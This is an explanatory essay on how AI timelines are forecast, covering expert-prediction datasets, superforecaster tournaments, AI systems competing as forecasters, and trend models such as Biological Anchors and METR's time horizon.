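Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular theories about AI predictions. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected this theory. The second, that people always predict AI is about twenty years away, did better. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. The two groups' graphs looked almost identical. Armstrong and Sotala concluded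 that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else.

That conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The public data recorded the method behind each prediction, but not whether the predictor was an expert. One method was "expert authority", which roughly meant an appeal to expert intuition without further argument. Exactly 62 predictions had that label, and the analysis treated it as marking the experts. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, among others, appeared as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was a mistake.

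Armstrong then recounted the predictions using AI Impacts' own classification of the people:

| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups no longer look alike, but this doesn't show that the experts are right. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose it as a career, which could explain why AGI researchers give early dates. Public statements are also a skewed sample. The dates in AI Impacts' cleaned, 65-entry *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* are roughly a decade earlier than those that similar people gave in surveys.

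After the recount, predictions still clustered around twenty years ahead in every group except "others", though the data are sparse. This seems to count against forecasters, because if they were converging on a fixed date, the remaining time should shrink as the years pass. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years away. But most of them were made within twenty years of one another, which is too short a period for much shrinkage to show. Armstrong and Sotala also noted that 15 predictions that had already failed resembled the rest. That is a small sample, and it excludes most long-range predictions because their dates had not passed by 2012.

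In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that AI predictions are less reliable than many other kinds but "still potentially fairly informative". Most of the individual predictions must be wrong by decades, since they contradict one another, but the middle of the distribution could still be about right. The median of Armstrong's original 95 dates was 2030, roughly the same as the Metaculus forecast in 2025. Nobody knows yet whether either is correct. The data therefore support much wider error bars on any one person's date, but they don't show that expertise is worthless. Sarma and colleagues still cited the original finding in 2026, even though it had been corrected.

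### Uneven abilities

Forecasting when AGI will arrive also requires its arrival to be an identifiable event, and it may not be one. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone could see when the Manhattan Project had succeeded, and the effects were immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI, because AI systems are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and because the economy takes decades to absorb a new technology.

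People who hold this view find a flaw in each way of defining AGI. Some definitions are based on effects, such as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. But whether AI can replace a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can determine whether it meets such a definition. Other definitions are based on what goes on inside the system, such as real understanding, which nobody knows how to observe. Most people fall back on test scores, which developers can raise without making the system useful.

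People who agree on an AI system's scores can still disagree on how to combine them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides intelligence into ten areas, following a theory of human cognitive abilities, and describes current systems as "jagged". If a system scored 90% in nine of the areas and 10% in memory, its ordinary average would be 82%, but its harmonic mean, which gives more weight to low scores, would be 50%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) averages over a range of such rules, but the choice of range is also a judgement.

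Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, thinks the problem has grown as AI has advanced. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. The differences between these ideas hardly mattered while AI was far from all of them, but the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'.

Her remedy is to name specific milestones, such as fully automated AI research or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise recommends tracking particular dangerous abilities. Sarma and colleagues add that "every task at expert level" remains a coherent definition of AGI however uneven AI's abilities are. But the unevenness makes any estimate of the remaining distance unreliable, because a system that beats humans in 80% of areas may be close to AGI or far from it.

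Precisely defined forecasting targets answer the objection only if they also measure something important. In 2024 over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought the definition too weak to matter for policy. More ambitious targets are often unfinished. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" replaces the single threshold with a scale for both performance and breadth, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework describes what future tests should be like without supplying any that could be run.

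### Forecasts that change what happens

Unlike a forecast of an eclipse, a forecast of AGI can change the date of the event, because AI companies and investors read it. An early date can attract money and talent, which brings AGI closer, or it can alarm regulators, who may delay it. The standard example of this effect is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip makers came to use it as a plan. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew that it would fall behind if it did not keep that pace.

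The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was impossible because any authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts the answer that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. As long as the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still be correct after people react to it. Suppose an AI company has a 20% chance of automating its research by 2030 if forecasters publish 0%, and the chance rises by half a point for every point they publish. If they publish 40%, the chance becomes 40%.

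Such a forecast can still be scored, but the score no longer rewards honesty. In this example, a forecaster who publishes the correct 40% expects a Brier score of 0.24. If she publishes 0%, the true chance falls to 20%, which makes the outcome more predictable, and her expected score improves to 0.20 even though her forecast is wrong.

The feedback from a forecast to its outcome matters only when the forecaster has influence. A tournament entrant whose number is one of many behind a median has no effect on the outcome, while the head of an AI company who announces a date can also spend money to meet it. One remedy is to ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of automation with and without a new law. But as *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) explains for AI systems that make predictions, a forecaster can then misreport the probabilities to influence the decision, in this case whether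 to pass the law. Forecasters could also keep their numbers secret until the question resolves, which removes the feedback but means nobody can use the forecast in the meantime.

Moore's law shows that a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts and still be accurate. The industry's belief in the trend helped keep it going, and anyone could check it by counting transistors. But a trend that depends on belief may end if people stop believing in it.

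### No shared standards of evidence

The philosopher Thomas Kuhn described young sciences as pre-paradigmatic when their practitioners disagree about what counts as evidence or even which questions to ask. Sarma and colleagues see signs of this in AI forecasting. If they are right, more data may not settle the disputes, because each side will interpret the data differently until someone finds a better way to frame the problem.

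Rivals can score a forecast without sharing a theory, as long as they accept the same rules for resolving it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, while *AI 2027* predicts a radical break. The two sides nevertheless wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025) together. Both expect existing tests to be mostly saturated by 2028 and AI to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. Forecasters would have to list those tasks before anyone could score the second prediction.

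Their agreement covers only the period before what they call strong AGI. Kuhn's problem reappears when forecasters have to decide what near-term results imply about later decades. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration faced this problem when they agreed on near-term questions to watch, because the answers to even the best of these questions were expected to narrow their disagreement about 2100 only slightly.

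### Which forecasts survive

The sceptical case is very strong against precise probabilities of extinction. No reference class, tested theory or track record supports them, and a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of a thousand might never find out. The case is just as strong against predicting a date for "AGI" without defining the term, since no outcome could prove the date wrong.

A defined but distant date, such as the AI Impacts survey's median for high-level machine intelligence, will at least prove true or false eventually. But nobody has yet shown skill at forecasts of this kind, so for now the median is evidence of what researchers believe and only weak evidence of when such machines will arrive. Sarma and colleagues similarly rate specific dates as low in robustness, but they rate trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier dates, as high. Their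 ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are rather than how well they have predicted outcomes, and a whole field can shift its forecasts in the wrong direction.

The objections to forecasting AI timelines barely apply to forecasts about defined events in the next few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor would keep those forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is one of them despite its subject, because it can be checked soon. A single result will provide little evidence about the quality of a forecast near 50%, but the group's model also implies how fast AI should improve before then, and those predictions can be scored sooner and in greater numbers.

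## The view that scored short-range questions can build the field

Even the sceptics accept forecasts of defined events in the next few years, and some researchers want to build the whole field on them. Philip Tetlock and the Forecasting Research Institute, which works with him, take political forecasting as their model. Political experts used to make predictions too vague to check. Tetlock asked them for probabilities and scored the answers once the outcomes were known, so researchers could find out who forecast well and what helped them.

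### What Tetlock's experiments found

Tetlock's first large study, Expert Political Judgment, ran for almost twenty years. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that 284 experts took part. Each question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. The main questions covered the next one, three or five years.

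The experts made some 28,000 predictions. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock's team later complained in *Long range subjective probability* that reviewers had often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Still, on questions in their own subject, specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields.

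The average also hid a difference between two kinds of expert. Those whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, who explained events with one big idea, did worse than those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more.

His next project tested whether forecasters could improve. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 with five teams and a control group. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about events a month to a year ahead, and the organisers chose ones for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%, so nobody could earn a good score on easy questions.

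The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout. They were more intelligent, more knowledgeable about politics and more open-minded than the other participants.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found support for three ways to raise accuracy, which they called training, teaming and tracking. Training taught people to reason about probabilities and avoid common biases. Teams shared information and discussed their reasons, and did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*. Tracking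 placed each year's best performers together in elite teams. These performers, roughly the top 2%, were the original superforecasters.

If the superforecasters had mostly been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average the following year. Mellers et al. (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, report that their scores did not slip back in either of the next two years. Some of this may have been due to the elite teams rather than the individuals, since working in a team improves everyone's forecasts. Whatever the source of their advantage, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times.

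### Why a median usually beats its members

Forecasting researchers also gain accuracy by combining forecasts. Suppose three people answer three questions, and each gives 80% to the correct answer on two and makes a bad mistake on the other.

| Forecaster | Question 1 (happened) | Question 2 (happened) | Question 3 (did not happen) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.24 |
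| B | 80% | 20% | 20% | 0.24 |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Median of the three | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.04 |

The other two members outvote each mistake, so the median is more accurate than any of the three. Real groups gain less, and a group's best member may well be more accurate than its median, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

For the mean of the forecasts, a gain is certain whenever people disagree:

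Squared error of the mean forecast = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

On Question 1, the mean forecast is 60%, with a squared error of 0.16. That equals the members' average squared error, 0.24, minus the variance of their forecasts, 0.08. Because variance is never negative, the mean's squared error can never exceed the members' average. The median has no such guarantee, but a single extreme forecast cannot move it far.

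Neither method removes an error that everyone shares. If A, B and C had all given 20% on Question 1 and been right on the other two, their median would have scored 0.24, the same as each of their individual scores. Shared errors matter in AI forecasting because many forecasters read the same few reports and watch the same few companies.

### A panel of experts who answer every month

The Institute's main attempt to apply these lessons to AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the 2050 median for AGI. Connacher Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe the panel's design in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Tetlock co-wrote the paper, as did Arvind Narayanan, who thinks that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy.

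The panel began in June 2025, and the Institute planned to run it for at least three years. In the first three monthly waves it had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answered the same questions.

Each wave has five or six questions. They cover what goes into AI (such as investment and electricity), what AI can do, how many people use it, and its effects on society. Some ask which of several broad scenarios the world will most resemble. The fourth wave, for example, covered AI research and the hiring and valuations of technology companies, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

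For a yes-or-no event, such as AI helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, panelists give a probability. For a quantity, such as the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath in 2030, they usually give three figures, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The Institute can use these figures to separate each forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement among forecasters. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounted for about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts.

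The Institute supplies past data and the resolution rules with each question. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the Institute adds prizes for accuracy, which it measures with proper scoring rules. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and the best explanations win prizes. They wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. Researchers can use these explanations to learn why people disagree, and later to check whether accurate forecasters reasoned differently from the rest.

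Asking the same people again also avoids a problem with one-off surveys, where the median can move from one survey to the next because different people answered. Sarma and colleagues think a repeated panel may help to separate real changes of mind from noise and to identify the experts who respond best to new evidence. This only works if people stay in the panel. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, but by only 4% after that.

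The experts who agreed to join also differ from those who declined. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who answered. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. When the Institute gives the underrepresented groups more weight, the results hardly change. But weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. For example, laboratory staff may have declined because of what they know.

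The questions that the panel itself resolves have caused the most trouble. One asked what share of panelists would say in December 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected its wording after readers of its post *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A panelist who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer as one for whom 30% is only a best guess.

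Metaculus relies on volunteers, who can revise their forecasts while a question is open. The site combines their forecasts into a "community prediction". Its AI questions range from the arrival of AGI to events a few months away, such as whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Forecasters in its seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, earn the most points by staying closest to the right answer for longest, which encourages them to update quickly. Metaculus gets revisions every day, while the Institute gets them at most once a month, but Metaculus cannot control who answers.

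### AI systems as forecasters

People who forecast AI may soon be able to delegate some of the work to AI. An AI forecaster is usually a language model with software that makes it search for evidence, divide the question into parts and combine several attempts. If such systems match the best human forecasters, researchers could collect far more forecasts than any human panel can supply.

The Institute tests them on ForecastBench. Epoch AI points out that a system cannot have learned the answers in training, because they are not yet known when it makes its forecasts. Half of the questions in each round are "market questions" from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics.

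*AIA Forecaster* claimed parity with superforecasters in 2025, but on questions whose answers were already known, so leaks are hard to rule out. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported its own result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. If the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time (a p-value of 0.41). Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing that the two are equal. The Institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

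On 5 September 2026, AI forecasters took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a public competition with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given an AI only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

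The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the results a lot, and the world's best forecasters do not necessarily enter. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose writer works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. A year earlier he wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans, but he now thinks they are close.

### Good Judgment's objections

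Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, rejects the claim of parity. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections are specific enough to check.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the human side of the comparison as out of date and too weak. The superforecasters made their predictions once, in July 2024, with little chance to update. They worked largely alone, without the teams that had helped in the original tournaments. The Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment would prefer a continuing contest in which humans can discuss and revise their forecasts.

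Good Judgment also objects to ForecastBench's questions. It argues in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the ones resolved so far are mostly short-range and rich in data, and computers are good at looking up data. Nobody has answered this objection yet. Results from the Metaculus Cup don't settle it, since the Cup lasts only four months.

Its most damaging charge is that AI models copy the market's forecasts. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a bet that pays a dollar amounts to a forecast of about 36%. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. An AI that repeated the market price would look skilful without adding any information.

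Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying would earn. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to an index on which 100 is perfect and always answering 50% earns 50. The figures for market questions in August 2026 were:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
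| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Most AI forecasters would therefore have done better by copying the price they were given. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than that price. But copying alone does not explain Cassi's score, because even copying the newer price on the day forecasts were due would have scored only about 72. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their written reasons.

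Whether Cassi really beat the market is less certain. With so many entries, a few will look good by luck, and no entry's lead over the market price is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be tested separately because other people had already singled them out. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but weaker for Cassi, because the Institute had singled it out for ranking high on many of the same questions.

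The best AI forecasters seem close to individual superforecasters at predicting events a few months ahead, but nobody has shown that they match a team of superforecasters. Nothing so far contradicts Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting political events such as elections.

### What cheap forecasts would make possible

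AI forecasting would be useful even if it only matched human superforecasters, because it is cheaper and faster. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7%, a rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The forecasts were close, though that does not show they were right.

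Researchers could use such systems to run experiments that are impossible with people. People can't forget how an event turned out, but a developer can clear an AI system's memory and repeat a hindcast many times. She can change one instruction or source of evidence, rerun hundreds of past questions, and measure the difference. Tetlock's team needed years of tournaments to test training and teamwork with human forecasters. The main danger is that the underlying model may have learned the answers in training, which would make a useless method appear accurate.

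AI forecasters could also answer conditional questions in large numbers. People have little patience for working through a thousand combinations of circumstances, but software can do it easily. However, AI systems did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them, about a year before Astral Codex Ten discussed the problem in 2026.

Conditional forecasts are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true. The Institute's researchers therefore use Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilisation. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it many times, which shows how likely each outcome is and how the decision affects it. Scores in Freeciv could show whether a way of asking conditional questions works at all, but a good score would not prove that a system understands the real economy.

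Many AI forecasters use the same few language models, so they may share mistakes that taking the median of their forecasts cannot remove. More forecasts therefore do not always provide more independent evidence.

### The assumption behind the programme

Tetlock and the Institute's approach depends on skill at near questions carrying over, at least in part, to distant ones. Otherwise they could build an excellent record for 2027 and learn nothing about 2045. To test this, Murphy and colleagues ask the same people about both near and distant events. They plan to check whether the most accurate short-run forecasters differ from the others in their views about the long run. Policymakers could use such a difference to decide whose distant forecasts to take more seriously, but it would not show that those forecasts are right.

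Skill at short-range forecasting may carry over to long-range questions. A forecaster's date for AGI usually depends on what she expects AI to do before then, so repeated mistakes about the next two years make that date less credible. Habits such as calibration and revising beliefs in response to evidence should also help at any range.

But skill also has to carry over from one subject to another. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly by forecasting politics, where it usually works well to start from how often similar events have happened and adjust a little. Astral Codex Ten suggests that this approach may work badly for AI, where top forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress, and that people with one big idea, such as steady gains from more computing power, may do better. Some forecasters reply that progress in different AI abilities is closely linked, so their many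 misses may amount to a single unlucky one.

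## The view that models of measured trends can make forecasting a science

Some researchers prefer to calculate their forecasts. They measure something that has changed steadily, such as the computing power used to train AI models, extend the trend, and write down every assumption they use to turn the trend into a predicted date. Anyone can then change an assumption to see how far the date moves, and check a few years later which assumptions failed. When a superforecaster gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, it is hard to tell which of her beliefs was wrong, because she weighed most of them in her head.

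The best-known forecast of this kind is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy and released in the post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). One reader of the post compared the framework to a climate model and ranked it far above polls of experts. The reader argued that people who disliked Cotra's numbers should keep the framework and put in their own numbers. Cotra was more cautious and described her estimates as "very much in flux".

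### How Biological Anchors produces a date

Cotra wanted to know when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. According to Epoch AI's guide to the method, she meant a single AI model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them.

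She started from the brain because it proves that general intelligence is possible. Her central estimate was that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that she then multiplied this by ten because engineered systems seemed less efficient than evolved ones. A human-level model would therefore need about 10¹⁶ operations a second to run.

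Training takes far more computation than running, and how much more depends on what counts as the brain's own training. Cotra considered six answers, which she called anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found them:

| Anchor | Basis | Central estimate (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes of experience per data point | 10³² | 15% |
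| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that all six estimates are much too low.

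For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra added up biological computation and then adjusted the total. She treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm, and assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. For the other anchors she relied on how artificial networks learn:

Training computation = operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

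A second of experience is the time in which a model processes as much as a person does in one second, which for text is three or four words. The number of data points comes from scaling laws, which are measured relations between a network's size and the amount of data it needs. The effective horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It might be the time it takes to read one sentence for a true-or-false quiz, or years for running a business. Nobody knew the right horizon for a transformative model, and Cotra called it her largest source of uncertainty.

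The remaining inputs determine when someone could pay for this much computation. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

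Together these rates come to about 1.3 doublings a year (0.4 from algorithms, 0.4 from prices and 0.5 from spending), or a factor of 2.5. Suppose the largest affordable run in 2025 is equivalent to 10²⁷ operations at 2020 efficiency. The medium-horizon anchor requires 30 million times as much, which is about 25 doublings. These take 19 years, so the model becomes affordable in 2044.

Cotra made this comparison for the whole range of possible requirements. She got a probability of about 8% that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

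### Cotra's revision and her critics

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 or earlier from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she now required less of the model. She had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, but had come to think that automating AI research would be enough, since much better AI would soon follow. Such a model could be smaller and could learn from shorter tasks. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. In the example above, a tenfold correction makes the date about two and a half years earlier.

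She also described pressures on her own judgement. Large changes to her forecast would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a reason to change it too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and people told her far more often that her dates were too late than that they were too early.

Several critics had already asked how much the calculation added to its assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews their arguments. The blogger nostalgebraist thought that the framework mostly restated one belief, that Moore's law would continue. If computing power keeps growing for long enough, he argued, someone will be able to meet almost any computing requirement, even that of rerunning evolution. He added that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image recognition, and that she admitted spending less time on this input than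 on any other.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to how Cotra handled uncertainty. She gave the training requirement a wide distribution but used single values for how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve. If nobody knows whether computation will double 1.3 or 2.5 times a year, the 25 doublings in the example could take 19 years or 10. A forecast with a fixed rate leaves out that uncertainty, so its range of dates is too narrow.

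Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach. He expected some new way of building AI to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. He also argued for earlier dates without relying on a particular discovery. He reasoned that either existing methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought, or researchers would have decades to find better ones.

Karnofsky wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that the method's many assumptions made it less reliable, but he still found it the most informative forecast available. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses that people had pointed out to him, and valued the method for setting rough limits on the date. It makes some sense as a limit on how late transformative AI could arrive, because training one giant model with 2020 methods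 is a brute-force route, and anyone who finds a cleverer route will get there earlier. The method is less convincing as a limit on how early it could arrive. Cotra's calculation gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Which input was wrong

By 2025 forecasters could compare some of these inputs with data. In 2023 Tom Davidson had extended Cotra's framework to include AI speeding up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. John Crox then checked both models against Epoch AI's measurements.

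Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They left out the growing length of training runs. Their large error was in algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimated the gain at 200% a year, a tripling. In total, effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the factor of about 3.6 they had expected. Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 imply growth by a factor of only 2.5, so the gap may be even wider for that period.

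Cotra's main source on algorithms had measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The requirement had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years, because she reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test like AlexNet's but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research suggested that the halving time should have been shorter instead, because matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements, and progress was much faster on the hardest tasks.

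The example shows how much this matters. Each row below keeps the same starting point in 2025 and the same requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ operations, and changes only the growth rate:

| Assumption | Doublings a year | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 1.3 | 2044 |
| Algorithms improve as fast as in the AlexNet study | 1.65 | 2040 |
| Algorithms triple in efficiency each year | 2.5 | 2035 |
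| All growth matches Epoch AI's measurement | 3.4 | 2032 |

The size of the requirement matters less. Making it ten times larger delays the date by two and a half years in the top row and one year in the bottom row. The critics who attacked the strange anchors were therefore disputing something that affects the date less than the growth rates do. Astral Codex Ten also points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Using only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, would have given nearly the same date.

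When Crox corrected the growth rates in Davidson's model, its forecast moved only from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to 2030, he also had to estimate how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already automate. He chose 2.5% of tasks and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers, and is too generous in treating that result as encouraging because it fits current opinion.

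Agreement with current opinion is also a poor test, since current opinion may be wrong. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody has tested the most unusual part of the framework, the link between a brain's computation and the computation needed to train a transformative model. For the same reason, the 2050 median has not been proved wrong, as a forecast for 2025 can be, although one of the inputs that produced it has failed.

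Some readers of Astral Codex Ten doubted that a single wrong parameter explained the miss. One noted that when Cotra shortened her timeline in 2022, she listed about five changes, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Her revision now seems to have moved the date in the right direction, but it didn't fix what turned out to be the largest error. A forecaster can adjust a model with many inputs in many ways to reach a date that has come to seem reasonable, so a revised date is weak evidence that the forecaster has found the error.

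### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can avoid comparing AI systems with brains by measuring what the systems can do and extending the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues, made this possible by introducing METR's time horizon.

METR first has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. Their success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a smooth curve to the results, which one can write as:

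Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)ᵏ)

The number k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, because the chance there is 1 ÷ 2. If a system has a horizon of one hour and k is 1, the curve gives 80% for tasks of 15 minutes and 20% for tasks of four hours. The AI system itself may finish a one-hour task in a few minutes.

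Kwa and colleagues then plotted the horizons of leading models against their release dates. On a scale where each step up is a doubling, models released since 2019 lay close to a straight line, and the horizon doubled about every 207 days. They extended the line and predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

Later models provide a test of the line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. The middle column below is simple arithmetic from that starting point, with one doubling every 207 days:

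| Model | Horizon on the 207-day trend | METR's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour (starting point) | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.5 hours | Almost 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.2 hours | About 12 hours |

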